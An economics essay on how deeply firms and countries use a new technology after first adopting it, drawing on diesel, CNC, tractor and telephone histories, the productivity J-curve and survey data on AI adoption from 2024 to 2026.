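When adoption is growing fastest, nearly half of people use the technology, but it does only 6% of the work. By year 10, the share of people using it has reached four fifths of its ceiling, while the share of work it does has reached barely a third of its own. Most of the change in how people work comes after the adoption forecast by the Bass model has begun to level off.

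The curve $d(a)$ would also have to shift as the technology improves, because a firm that adopts AI in 2028 will start with better tools than one that adopted in 2024. A threshold model can account for this more easily than an imitation model, because its firms can weigh benefit against cost task by task and add tasks as the cost falls.

The ceiling problem also applies to depth, for which there is much less data. The Census Bureau has 24 comparable surveys of how many firms use AI, but no official series on depth is long enough to fit a curve to. So for now, the shape of $d(a)$ has to come from earlier technologies.

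## How quickly does use deepen inside a firm that has adopted?

Few studies have followed a technology inside firms after the first purchase, and most of those are about machines. Fuentelsaz, Gomez and Polo point out that most innovations are divisible, so a firm can start with one machine or one department and expand its use later.

### Diesel locomotives

Railroads are an unusually clear case because they reported how many locomotives of each kind they owned. In *Innovation and Technical Change in the Railroad Industry*, Mansfield (1965) summarised his 1963 study of how quickly railroads that had begun buying diesels replaced the rest of their steam fleets. He picked 30 large American railroads at random and counted the years each took to go from 10% diesel to 90%. The average was nine years. Six railroads took three or four years, eleven took eight to ten, and three took fourteen or more.

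Those nine years leave out the beginning and end of the change. If a railroad's fleet followed a logistic curve, going from 1% to 99% diesel at the same pace would take about 19 years. It took about 15 years for all the major railroads to start using diesels, so diesels took roughly as long to spread within a railroad as among railroads.

To explain the differences, Mansfield looked at how many of its remaining places for a diesel each railroad filled in a year:

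$$W_t = \frac{D_{t+1}-D_t}{N/r-D_t}$$

Here $D_t$ is the number of diesels the railroad owns in year $t$, $N$ is the number of steam locomotives it started with, and $r$ is the number of steam locomotives that one diesel replaces. A railroad with 300 steam locomotives and $r = 3$ needs 100 diesels. If it owns 40 and buys 15 more, it has bought a quarter of the 60 it still needed.

Mansfield expected a railroad to convert to diesels faster if they earned it a higher return, if it had waited longer before starting, if it was small, and if it had plenty of cash or other liquid assets. Together these four factors explained about 70% of the variation in speed. Waiting had by far the strongest effect, presumably because railroads that started late had watched others use diesels and knew better what to expect. Liquidity also mattered. The evidence for the other two is weaker than Mansfield's summary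 suggests, since the estimate for the rate of return was less than twice its standard error and the estimate for size was barely larger than its standard error. He calculated the returns from the railroads' rough estimates of how soon a diesel paid for itself, and errors in such estimates tend to hide a real effect.

Mansfield repeated the analysis using data on how much each kind of locomotive was used in freight service, rather than how many each railroad owned. He still found large differences between railroads, though smaller than before. By this measure, the age of a railroad's steam locomotives also affected how quickly it replaced them, as one would expect if owners considered how much life their old engines had left.

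But old engines are only part of the explanation. Jovanovic and MacDonald (1993), in *Competitive Diffusion*, point out that railroads kept buying new steam locomotives long after the diesel came into use, which a company just waiting for its old ones to wear out would not do. They argue that learning about a new technology is costly and that firms differ in how much they have learned. Steam may also have remained the better purchase for some routes for a while, but the argument fits Mansfield's finding that late starters moved faster.

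### Machine tools in British engineering

Computer numerically controlled (CNC) machine tools are lathes, mills and similar machines that cut metal by following a program. Battisti and Stoneman (2003), in *Inter- and intra-firm effects in the diffusion of new process technology*, studied their spread through British engineering and metalworking. Many years after the first firms bought CNC tools, most firms could be using them while the tools produced only a small part of the industry's output, because the typical user still did much of its work on other machines. Battisti and Stoneman also projected the data backwards to estimate earlier years, and these estimates suggest that the share of output made with CNC tools had always lagged behind the share of firms using them. The number of firms using a technology can therefore be a poor guide to how much they use it.

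When depth lags behind breadth, growth in total use comes increasingly from deeper use rather than from new adopters. In the invented example that combined a Bass curve with ten years of steady deepening, new adopters account for about half of the proportional growth in total use between years 6 and 10, a quarter between years 10 and 15, and a tenth between years 15 and 20. Growth in household electricity use also shifted from new connections towards greater use per home.

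Researchers disagree about what makes firms deepen their use. In the older theory, a technology spreads through a firm because each use reduces uncertainty about the next. In *Intrafirm Diffusion of New Technologies* (1997), Stoneman and Battisti found little support for the field's seminal model, presumably Mansfield's. The level of use depended instead on how long ago the firm first adopted, its size, and the other technologies it had.

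Battisti and Stoneman (2005), in *The intra-firm diffusion of new process technologies*, then used the CNC data to test a different theory, that firms extend their use of a technology as far as is profitable. They had no direct measure of profitability, so they used firm characteristics instead. The results were consistent with this theory and gave little support to the idea that learning drives the spread of a technology within a firm. Firm size and complementary technologies were both related to the extent of use.

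This can be consistent with the diesel evidence. American railroads were deciding about a new kind of locomotive before they knew its returns, whereas British engineers had been able to watch CNC tools at work for many years. Learning may matter most when a technology is young, and costs and benefits afterwards. AI is young, but it also changes so quickly that what a firm learned about it two years ago may no longer be true.

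### What a plant pays to learn

*Sunk Costs and the Depth and Probability of Technology Adoption* (Astebro, 2004) combines learning and profitability. Astebro studied CNC tools and computer-aided design (CAD), software for drawing parts and products, and defined depth as how far firms exploit a technology's advantages. In his theory, a plant cannot recover the cost of learning, so the cost is worth paying only if the plant can spread it over enough output.

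Plant size predicted adoption, but firm size did not. That makes sense if each plant has to do its own learning, because a large firm made up of small plants then has no advantage. Learning costs also came in blocks, so a plant's use is likely to rise in jumps.

These costs affected both whether a plant adopted and how deeply, but plant-specific factors caused much more variation in depth than in adoption. A forecaster who knows the size of every plant in an industry can therefore make a reasonable guess at which ones will adopt, but a much worse guess at how deeply each will use the technology.

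### A threshold for each task

A simple model can bring these findings together. The threshold models of first adoption have one threshold for each firm. Here each task inside the firm has its own. The firm applies the technology to task $j$ if

$$s_j > r_j + c_j + \frac{k_j}{n}$$

where $s_j$ is the yearly saving from having the technology do the task, $r_j$ is the yearly cost of running it, $c_j$ is the yearly cost of checking and correcting its work, $k_j$ is the one-time cost of setting it up for that task, including training, and $n$ is the number of years over which the firm spreads that cost. Depth is the share of the firm's tasks that pass the test.

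The table gives invented figures for an office that is considering an AI tool for five tasks, each taking a fifth of its staff's time. Amounts are in thousands of dollars a year, with set-up costs spread over the years of use.

| Task | Saving | Running | Checking | Set-up | Total cost | Total if every cost halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing routine letters | 12 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
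| Processing invoices | 10 | 1 | 2 | 12 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Answering customers' questions | 14 | 4 | 16 | 14 | 34 | 17 |
| Preparing the annual accounts | 15 | 3 | 30 | 7 | 40 | 20 |
| Negotiating with suppliers | 8 | 2 | 36 | 10 | 48 | 24 |

At first only the letters save more than they cost, so depth is 20%. When every cost halves, processing invoices costs \$7,500 and saves \$10,000, so the office adds it and depth rises to 40%. If costs halve again, customers' questions and the accounts both become worth adding, and depth rises to 80%. After a third halving, the office adds the negotiations. Costs fall by the same proportion each time, but the office adds one task, then two, then one.

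Which tasks the office adds next depends on which cost falls. If the tool became free to run but nothing else changed, the office would add no tasks, because checking and set-up alone cost more than the saving on each of the other four. If the tool became so reliable that nobody had to check its work, the office would add the accounts next instead of the invoices, because set-up costs would still keep it from using the tool for invoices. A forecast of depth that uses only the falling price of AI could therefore be badly wrong, even if the price forecast is right.

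Office size matters in the way Astebro found. An office with twice as much work would save twice as much and pay twice as much for running and checking, but its set-up costs would stay the same. For invoices it would save \$20,000 a year at a cost of \$18,000, so it would use the tool for two tasks, while the smaller office would use it for only one at the same prices.

Suppose an industry contains a thousand offices like the one in the table. Once they all use the tool for letters, breadth is 100% and depth is 20%. A forecaster who fitted a diffusion curve to the number of users would correctly conclude that breadth had reached its ceiling. But the curve would be the same whether the other four tasks were one price cut away from the threshold or would never reach it. American firms that use AI in three or fewer of the Census Bureau's 15 business functions could be in either position.

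The model treats tasks as separate, although a firm that has digitised its invoices for one purpose can probably use them cheaply for another. This may be why other technologies mattered in the British data. The model also assumes that firms know their costs and savings, while the railroads apparently had to learn theirs. Finally, it omits set-up costs that belong to the whole organisation rather than to any one task.

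### Countries that have the same technology

If depth depends on costs and savings that differ between users, countries with access to the same technology may settle at very different levels of use. Records of national use go back much further and cover many more technologies than records from inside firms. But national figures usually combine breadth and depth, so they are weaker evidence about depth than a study of firms.

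One way to measure how far a country lags in using a technology is to count the years since the United States had the same level of use. According to Comin and Mestieri's survey of technology diffusion, Uruguay produced as much electricity per person in 1990 as the United States had in 1949, a lag of 41 years. Spain had as many personal computers per person in 2002 as the United States had in 1989, a lag of 13 years. Both countries already had the technology but used it less. The survey also cites a study of cotton mills around 1910 that attributes most of the difference in productivity between countries to how intensively the mills used their spindles and looms.

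Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, separate late arrival from low use for 25 technologies in 139 countries. They found that use of a given technology over time follows a similarly shaped curve in every country. Later arrival shifts a country's curve to the right, and lower use, after allowing for income, shifts it down. They interpret the downward shift as lower intensity of use.

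Arrival times have converged across countries because the delay shrank faster outside the West than in it. The average country got mechanical spindles 130 years after their invention in 1779, but got the internet six years after its invention. Intensity of use has diverged, however, and the gap between Western and other countries is wider for newer inventions than for older ones. Across all the technologies, the average country's intensity is 47% of the Western level.

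The divergence may have happened in one step rather than steadily. Comin and Mestieri's averages for individual technologies imply that the seven invented before 1860 reached about 72% of the Western level in the average country. The ten invented between 1876 and 1912, including the telephone, electricity and the car, reached about 40%, and the eight invented between 1931 and 1983 reached about 53%. So the gap did not clearly keep growing after the telephone. Comin and Mestieri considered a break around 1860 but found that a steady decline fitted their data better. The comparison is rough because the data cover different sets of countries for different technologies, with only 16 to 24 countries for heart surgery and organ transplants.

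They then used a model to estimate how much these differences affected income. Between 1820 and 2000, the ratio of average income in Western countries to that elsewhere grew by a factor of 3.9, and differences in the arrival and use of technology alone would have raised it by a factor of 2.9. Late arrival accounts for much of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and low intensity of use accounts for the divergence in the twentieth. *An Intensive Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, a working paper on 15 technologies, attributes about 40% of the variation in income per person to differences in intensity. These estimates don't show why some countries use a technology more than others do.

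The divergence in long-run intensity is compatible with countries converging in their use of any one technology. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006), in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, looked at about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries and found that, within a typical technology, countries' levels of use converged by 4% a year, a rate that would close half of a gap in about 17 years. Countries draw closer together because a late start matters less as the years pass. The long-run difference in intensity remains, and it is larger for cars than for spindles.

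Because logistic curves fit measures of total use badly, the survey by Comin and Mestieri describes the typical curve with a different equation:

$$\ln Y_t = \beta_1 + \beta_2 t + \beta_3 \ln(t-\tau-D)$$

$Y_t$ is the amount of use in year $t$, $\tau$ is the year of invention, and $D$ is how many years the technology took to arrive. $\beta_1$ sets the country's level of use, $\beta_2$ its long-run growth and $\beta_3$ the strength of the early surge. The yearly growth rate is roughly $\beta_2 + \beta_3/(t-\tau-D)$, which falls over time but never drops below $\beta_2$. With invented values of 1% for $\beta_2$ and 1 for $\beta_3$, use grows by about 11% a year ten years after the technology arrives, 3% a year after fifty years and 2% a year after a hundred. The curve has no ceiling, but a forecaster who saw only the slowdown could easily mistake it for saturation.

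Newer technologies may be spreading more evenly across countries. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended Comin and Mestieri's method to 31 technologies, adding recent digital ones and renewable energy. The average delay before a technology reached a country fell from 50 years for those invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. Intensity of use in developing economies is 53% of the level in advanced ones. This gap has widened for older technologies but shows signs of closing for those invented after 2000. The records for these newer technologies are still short, though, and a country's long-run intensity is as hard to estimate from early data as the ceiling of a logistic curve.

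## Why did deeper automation wait for other changes?

A firm cannot always deepen its use of a technology by buying more of it. In the invented office with five tasks, the costs of using an AI tool simply fell until another task was worth adding, but in practice someone has to bring those costs down. The manufacturer may have to redesign the product, or the user may have to reorganise. American corn farmers had to wait for a different tractor, and the telephone company AT&T spent decades fitting automatic exchanges into the rest of its business.

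### A tractor that could not weed corn

The tractor era in American farming began in 1917 with Ford's Fordson. It was small and cheap, it worked with the ploughs and grain harvesters farmers already had, and by the early 1920s it made up three quarters of US tractor sales. But it sat too low to drive through growing corn without crushing the plants, so it could not weed between the rows. *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* (Gross, 2017) cites a 1922 study which found that tractors of this type could do 77% of the field operations for common grains but only 38% of those for row crops such as corn.

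To a corn farmer, the tractor was worth even less than the 38% suggests. The jobs it could not do still took four to six horses, and five or six could work the whole farm without a tractor, so a farmer who bought one could sell one or two horses at most. A technology that automates only some of the tasks in a job can save little for the same reason. The big saving comes when it does enough of the tasks for the owner to give up the old method altogether.

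The tractor industry knew about the problem but was slow to solve it. International Harvester was developing an all-purpose tractor by 1919. In 1921 its executives voted to stop funding the project, which survived only because the firm's president had set money aside for it. Ford had no such project. International Harvester began selling the Farmall in 1925. The Farmall had high clearance and adjustable wheel spacing, and could plough, weed and harvest both row crops and small grains. Deere brought out a competitor in 1928 and Allis-Chalmers in 1930. Row-crop tractors made up 9% of the four main manufacturers' output in 1925–28, 33% in 1929–32 and 87% in 1937–40.

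The table gives the share of farms with a tractor in two wheat states, two corn states and one state that grew little of either.

| State | Main crop | 1920 | 1925 | 1930 | 1940 | 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Dakota | Wheat | 15% | 21% | 44% | 59% | 89% |
| Kansas | Wheat | 10% | 17% | 36% | 54% | 75% |
| Iowa | Corn | 9% | 17% | 29% | 55% | 79% |
| Illinois | Corn | 9% | 18% | 31% | 52% | 73% |
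| Michigan | Little of either | 3% | 10% | 20% | 33% | 72% |

The wheat states pulled ahead in tractor ownership between 1925 and 1930, and the corn states nearly caught up over the next ten years. Gross finds the same pattern in about a thousand Midwestern counties. Between 1925 and 1930, tractor ownership rose by about nine percentage points more in a county with 20% of its farmland in wheat than in one with none, while the amount of corn made no difference. In the 1930s, the roles of the two crops reversed. Gross estimates that if corn counties had kept pace with wheat counties, 32% of Midwestern farms would have had a tractor in 1930 instead of 26%.

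The Corn Belt was not very far behind in tractor ownership. If ownership in Iowa grew steadily during the 1930s, it reached North Dakota's 1930 level in about 1936. But ownership figures leave out much of the difference in how much of the farm work tractors did. Nearly three in ten Iowa farms had a tractor in 1930, when most of the tractors in use could not weed corn, so their owners must have kept horses for the rest of the work. Olmstead, in *The Diffusion of the Tractor in American Agriculture*, describes a long stage in which farms used both horses and tractors, and attributes it largely to the technical limits of the early machines. The 1940 census, which recorded the age of each farm's newest tractor, found that tractors made before 1930 were much more common in wheat counties and those made after 1935 were much more common in corn counties.

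The timing alone is weak evidence, because the Depression, the New Deal and hybrid corn all reached farmers in the same decade as the row-crop tractor. The historian Sally Clarke attributes the surge in tractor buying in the 1930s to New Deal loans and price supports, which helped farmers who were short of cash. But Gross points out that about 80% of Midwestern farms had a car in 1930 while only about 25% had a tractor, and that farmers in the Dakotas led the country in buying tractors during a wave of foreclosures. His result for the 1930s holds up when he controls for farm size, mortgage debt and New Deal spending, but it shrinks by nearly half when he looks only at the states that adopted hybrid corn earliest.

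Gross argues that the redesign was slow because manufacturers start with users who already have equipment to go with the new machine. A general design costs more to develop, and competitors soon copy it. Part of the benefit also goes to makers of other equipment, such as those who hurried to build corn and cotton harvesters once the Farmall existed.

Improving the tractor was not enough to spread it everywhere. In most of the South, only 4% of farms had one in 1940, compared with 21% in Oklahoma and Texas, although cotton farmers in both places could buy the same machines. Gross cites the economic historian Warren Whatley, who argues that the difference came from how farmers hired labour. Nobody had a working mechanical cotton picker, so every farm needed many workers at harvest. Southern landlords secured these workers with year-long sharecropping contracts, so the landlords had little reason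 to save labour in spring. Farmers near the Mexican border could hire migrant pickers for the harvest and use tractors for the rest of the year.

### Why AT&T kept its operators

Almon Strowger invented an automatic telephone exchange in 1889, but AT&T, by far the largest American telephone company, did not open its first dial service until 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia. Dial service had reached 32% of its system by 1930 and 60% by 1940. AT&T replaced its last local operators, on Santa Catalina Island in California, in 1978.

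Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, study AT&T's delay in automating telephone switching because the company had so few of the usual reasons for delay. It had money, skilled engineers and its own equipment factory, and the task was narrow. An operator connected two callers by plugging a wire into a switchboard. AT&T also had a strong motive to automate, because the number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of subscribers. With 45,000 subscribers, there are more than a billion possible pairs. In big cities AT&T needed ever more operators, and better ones, to handle the connections. By 1920, 65% of telephone industry workers whose occupation is known were operators.

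Automation was delayed partly because the equipment had to improve first, as with the tractor. In tests in the early 1900s, automatic equipment was no cheaper than operators and gave no better service. AT&T did not judge it good enough to recommend for large cities until around 1917. But some small independent companies had been using Strowger's system for years, especially in rural places where it was hard to staff a switchboard day and night.

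AT&T also had to change much of the rest of its business, because it had built everything around the operators. They timed calls, wrote the billing tickets, and helped customers who were lost or had an emergency. Before it could remove them, the company needed:

- telephones with dials, new numbers and new directories
- a way to dial the names of exchanges, which it solved by putting letters next to the digits
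- other arrangements for billing, information and emergency calls
- rewired or entirely new buildings, and mechanics to maintain the machines
- customers who knew how to dial, whom it taught through newspapers, radio, cinema and demonstrations
- regulators' approval for new prices, since its costs had shifted from wages to equipment

Feigenbaum and Gross use a small model to show how such links can block automation. Suppose a company has several activities, such as billing and directories, and each combines call switching with one task of its own. In this example, with invented figures, each activity costs \$100 before any savings. A machine saves \$10 on each task it takes over, and using the same method for both tasks in an activity, whether manual or automatic, saves \$15 because they fit together.

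| What the company automates | Saving from machines | Saving from matching methods | Cost per activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | \$0 | \$15 | \$85 |
| Switching only | \$10 | \$0 | \$90 |
| Everything | \$20 | \$15 | \$65 |

Automating switching alone raises the cost, even if the machines are free, so a manager who tried it would conclude that the machine did not work. Automating everything is by far the cheapest way to operate, but the company has to buy all the machines at once.

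The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Shane Greenstein coined the term co-invention for the inventing that users do to fit a technology to their business, and their business to the technology. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the idea to explain why general-purpose technologies spread slowly at first and take time to raise productivity. With tractors, by contrast, manufacturers did most of the inventing and a farmer could buy the result. Co-invention can get easier with practice. AT&T, for example, eventually had a standard procedure for converting an exchange, from installing the equipment and handing out telephones to connecting the wires on the appointed day.

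Cities that switched to dial still kept many of their operators. Feigenbaum and Gross compared 261 smaller cities that switched before the 1940 census with others that had not. The switch cut the number of operators by nearly half, whereas AT&T's engineers had expected machines to reduce the need for them by 70 to 80%. Operators still handled long-distance, information and emergency calls. The local telephone companies took on more clerks and mechanics, and their total employment fell by about 30%.

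The largest cities converted first, again because they had more possible connections. Of the 50 largest cities in the study, 98% had at least partly converted by 1940, compared with 79% of the next 50, 31% of those ranked 101 to 500, and 7% of the rest. If the machine saves a fixed amount on each possible connection, a city with ten times as many subscribers as a town saves about a hundred times as much. Small exchanges had to wait until the equipment improved or the town grew, and in 1940 more than two fifths of Americans still lived in rural areas.

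Organisation therefore explains only part of the 90 years. Feigenbaum and Gross use it mainly to explain the three decades before 1919, when the equipment was also poor, and attribute most of the next six decades to the size of local markets. AT&T was also a regulated monopoly, which may have weakened its incentive to cut costs. Britain and Australia took about as long, but their telephone services were state-run, so they do not show how long automation would have taken under competition.

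### Why measured productivity can dip and then overshoot

Spending on reorganisation is hard to identify in economic statistics. Statisticians count a machine that a firm buys as investment, but when the firm's own staff redesign a process or train colleagues, the statistics include their working hours and usually omit the asset they create. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* that this makes a new general-purpose technology look less productive than it is at first and more productive than it is later. The name describes the shape of the error over time, which dips and then rises.

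Suppose a firm has 100 workers who produce \$10 million of goods a year. For two years, ten of them stop making goods and redesign the business around a new technology. Then they go back to making goods, and the new process adds \$400,000 a year to output.

| Period | Goods produced per year | Uncounted work on the new process per year | Measured output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | \$10 million | none | \$100,000 |
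| Years 1 and 2 | \$9 million | \$1 million | \$90,000 |
| From year 3 | \$10.4 million | none | \$104,000 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% and then rises to 4% above where it started, and both changes are misleading. In the first two years the workers produce as much as before, but a tenth of their output is a process that nobody counts. From year 3 the firm has a \$2 million asset that is missing from its accounts. If \$400,000 a year is an ordinary return on that asset, the firm is no more efficient than before at turning inputs into output.

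For a whole economy, Brynjolfsson and colleagues express the error in yearly productivity growth in a formula. For one kind of capital, it is

$$g^* - g = \left(\frac{\lambda}{z}-1\right)\frac{zI}{Y}\,(g_I-g_K)$$

Here $g^*$ is true productivity growth and $g$ is measured growth. The first bracket is the uncounted investment per counted dollar, and $zI/Y$ is counted investment as a share of output. $g_I$ and $g_K$ are the growth rates of investment and the capital stock. Suppose firms spend 1% of output on a new technology and each dollar comes with \$4 of uncounted spending. If investment grows by 25% a year and the capital stock by 15%, measured growth is 0.4 percentage points too low. If investment later grows by 5% and the capital stock by 10%, measured growth is 0.2 points too high. Once investment and the capital stock grow at the same rate, the error disappears, even though the uncounted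 spending continues.

Nobody can directly observe what firms spend on assets missing from their books, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer it from the stock market. If investors value a firm at more than its recorded assets, the difference may be the value of the missing ones. After adjusting for the missing assets that go with computer hardware and software, they estimate that the level of US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official figure.

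This method assumes that share prices are right. A firm can also be worth more than its assets because it faces little competition or because investors are too optimistic, so a bubble in technology shares would look like a surge in hidden investment.

Their figures also show that the wait can be long. The gap was 11.3% at the end of 2004, according to the working paper's summary, and it was widening. Official figures understated productivity growth by an average of about 0.3 points a year between 2004 and 2017, so the overshoot had still not outweighed the dip decades after firms began buying computers.

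### What would refute a J-curve

If firms adopt AI and productivity stalls, the technology may be worth less than its supporters hoped, a rival explanation that Brynjolfsson and colleagues list. But supporters can use the J-curve to explain away almost any disappointing result by saying that firms are still investing, since there is no end date for that investment in the theory.

One testable claim of the theory is that the hidden spending is large enough to explain the slowdown in American economic growth, which averaged 2.72% a year from 2000 to 2007 and 2.17% from 2010 to 2017. In a 2018 draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that for AI to explain the whole slowdown, firms would have needed to invest an extra \$107 billion a year that nobody counted. Measured corporate investment in AI was \$26 to \$39 billion in 2016, so the hidden spending would have had to be 2.7 to 4.1 times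 as large. They thought this plausible for 2017 but not for earlier years, when firms spent much less on AI, so under the theory AI could not have caused most of the slowdown.

The same check applies to firms now. Baslandze and colleagues found low spending on AI, which suggests that few adopters are reorganising. If so, a J-curve cannot explain weak results, and shallow use is the simpler explanation. But a spending survey may miss the hours that staff put into redesigning their own work, so records of how employees at adopting firms spend their time would be better evidence.

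The model also requires the later returns on the hidden assets to be worth what they cost. If investment in AI slows until it grows no faster than the existing stock, and measured productivity never overshoots, the theory is wrong about AI. Comparing firms could settle the question sooner. If the theory is right, the firms that reorganised most should do worse than other adopters at first and better later. If firms that only bought the software do just as well after several years, the reorganisation was not what mattered. A forecaster who relies on a J-curve should say in advance how many years the dip will last.

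### AI in American factories

McElheran and colleagues provide the most direct test of a J-curve for AI so far. They worked with the Census Bureau on surveys of American manufacturers covering 2017 and 2021, before generative AI was widely available. Plants used AI for jobs such as spotting defects, scheduling production and predicting when machines would need maintenance. About 23% of plants used some AI in 2021, but adoption was about 8% when weighted by how intensively they used it.

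Plants that used more AI were less productive at first. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with 1.3% lower total factor productivity, after controlling for many other differences between plants. When McElheran and colleagues used differences in plants' access to AI skills to isolate the effect of adoption, the estimated loss grew to about 44%. A loss that large is hard to believe for a typical plant, but they say the estimate applies only to plants whose decision to adopt depended on having those skills, not to firms that were already well prepared.

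Measurement error does not fully explain the losses. Stocks of half-finished goods grew, and plants bought more robots and cut staff. Older plants lost the most, and about half of their loss came from abandoning management routines that had worked well, such as regular reviews of performance. The firm in the numerical example, by contrast, produced as much as ever while it reorganised. A factory that loses output because its new system disrupts the old one gains nothing from the loss except whatever it learns.

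Later results were better. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use went with about 2% higher growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2021. Among firms of all ages, greater use went with 0.8% growth in employment over four years when the sector's employment fell by 1.5%. But these figures cover only surviving businesses, so they leave out any that adopted AI, did badly and closed. The surveys also did not record the year each plant adopted AI, so they cannot show how long the dip lasted.

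Generative AI may produce a smaller dip, because an employee can start using a chatbot without anyone moving a machine, and AI may be able to do some of the reorganising itself. But deeper uses that change how a whole department works seem more likely to resemble the factory case.

The barriers in these factories resemble those in both of the older histories. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, report that plants most often cited cost and the lack of a suitable use, followed by a lack of expertise. Plants with cloud computing, predictive software and structured management were more likely to use AI, but plants that were already more productive were not. A plant with no suitable use for AI is much like an Iowa farmer in 1920, who could do little until someone built a better tractor. A plant that lacks expertise has a problem more like AT&T's,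 and can start working on it now.

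## Is AI use levelling off or still deepening?

A factory waiting for a better AI tool may report the same shallow use today as one that already has all the AI it will ever want. Researchers can tell them apart only by tracking whether use deepens and spreads to new work over time.

### Light bulb, dynamo and microscope

Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, sort inventions by how long they raise productivity growth. The light bulb let people see better and have fewer accidents at work. Productivity grew faster while bulbs spread. Once every workplace had them, output per hour stayed higher but grew at its old rate. The dynamo also spread widely, but it allowed factory owners to reorganise production, and each new way of doing so gave growth another temporary boost. The compound microscope made research more efficient, which lowered the cost of later inventions.

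Suppose a light bulb raises output per hour by 2% over ten years, or about 0.2 percentage points a year, and then adds no further growth. If a dynamo prompts a new invention of that size every five years, two are always spreading after the first five years, and annual growth is 0.4 points higher. Once the inventions stop, the extra growth fades to nothing within ten years.

Baily and colleagues judge whether AI is a general-purpose technology partly by how widely people adopt it. But people adopted the light bulb widely too, so a forecaster of depth learns more by asking whether each adopter's use of AI keeps growing. Baily and colleagues' other criteria suggest four more questions: whether new kinds of use appear, whether users build products and processes on AI, whether AI keeps improving, and whether it speeds up research.

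In 2025, Baily and colleagues found "substantial evidence" that generative AI was both a dynamo and a microscope. In the peer-reviewed version a year later, they called the evidence "suggestive".

### The 2025 slowdown

In the summer of 2025 some measures of AI use stopped rising or fell, which could have been the first sign of a ceiling. The Census Bureau's measure of AI use among firms with at least 250 employees was 14.9% in June and fell over the following months. Use of generative AI at work also fell in a survey by Hartley and colleagues, the only survey in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's tally that shows a decline.

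The figure for large firms is noisy because the Bureau's sample includes few of them. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that the share of firms of all sizes using AI grew by 68% in the year to September 2025. The jump in November came almost entirely from the Bureau's new wording of the question, so it is not evidence of a recovery. Over the next eleven months the share rose from 17.3% to 24.6%, which does suggest a recovery because the question stayed the same.

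The Bureau's figures for large firms before and after the change of wording are not directly comparable, but they can be roughly adjusted. The new wording raised the national figure by about 70%. If it did the same for large firms, their 14.9% would have become about 26%, which is below the 40.7% they averaged in the months before October 2026. The broader question may have raised the figure more for large firms than for small ones, but it would have had to nearly triple the large-firm figure to account for the whole rise.

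The best quarterly data on workers come from an online survey designed to match the US working-age population. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) gives the share of workers who use generative AI for their jobs. Two companion series cover the working time that people say AI saved them (*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*) and the share of hours in computer and mathematical jobs spent using it (*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*). The third column shows the time saved per user, which is the time saved divided by the share of workers who use AI.

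| Quarter | Workers using generative AI | Time saved, all workers | Time saved per user | Hours assisted, computer and mathematical jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 31.0% | 1.4% | 4.5% | 9.2% |
| Q1 2025 | 32.7% | 1.6% | 4.9% | 9.6% |
| Q2 2025 | 35.1% | 1.8% | 5.2% | 11.9% |
| Q3 2025 | 37.4% | 1.7% | 4.7% | 10.4% |
| Q4 2025 | 40.7% | 2.0% | 4.9% | 9.7% |
| Q1 2026 | 43.4% | 2.2% | 5.0% | 11.8% |
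| Q2 2026 | 45.2% | 2.2% | 4.8% | 15.1% |

The share of workers using AI rose in every quarter of 2025, but depth of use dipped. Time saved per user fell in the third quarter, and AI-assisted hours in computer and mathematical jobs fell for two quarters in a row.

The dip in computer and mathematical jobs may be noise. The survey covers roughly 3,500 workers a quarter, and these jobs make up about 4% of American employment, so the figure for them is probably based on around 150 people. If the share of hours they spend with AI has a standard deviation of 20 points, which is a guess, the standard error of a change between two quarters is about 2.3 points. The fall from 11.9% to 9.7% was about that size. The rise to 15.1% by the spring of 2026 was more than twice as large, so it is more likely to be real.

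So breadth did not stall in 2025. Depth may have paused for a few months, but the data are too noisy to be sure.

The share of firms using AI may still be nearing a ceiling among those whose executives answer surveys. The Stanford lab reports forecasts from senior executives in seven countries, collected between May and July 2026. On balance, only 4% of firms expected to go from using no AI to using some over the next three years. In most of the countries, executives expected fewer firms to use generative AI, with the largest declines in the United States, Britain and Germany. If these forecasts are right, nearly all further growth at these firms will have to come from deeper use, though executives may be poor forecasters of a technology this new.

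### Does use per adopter keep rising?

The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* uses the same survey of workers. The share who had used generative AI for work in the previous week rose from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of all work hours in which people used it rose from 4.1% to 6.3%. The blog concludes that more people are using AI and that existing users are relying on it more heavily.

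The figures support the first claim much better than the second. Dividing the hours by the number of users shows that the average user spent about 14.5% of their working time with AI at the start and 16% at the end. The number of users grew by 39% and the time each spent with AI by only about a tenth, so about three quarters of the growth in hours came from having more users.

A 10% increase over that period is about 6% a year, close to the 5% a year by which electricity use per home grew in the early decades of household electricity, so the slow rise fits either comparison. Time saved per user is less encouraging because it has stayed at about 5% since early 2025.

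Averages like these can hide deepening use among existing users, because newcomers tend to be light users. If everyone who used AI in 2024 still does, and newcomers use it for 10% of their hours, the original users would have to use it for about 18% of theirs, up from 14.5%, to produce the 2026 total. To check this, researchers would need to follow the same people over time.

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) find in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that workers who have used generative AI for longer use it for more of their tasks. Workers whose jobs include a task that AI suits well are also more likely to use it for their other tasks. They suggest that a worker makes a one-time effort to learn the tool for an obvious use and then applies it elsewhere. If so, use will keep deepening as people gain experience, even without better models.

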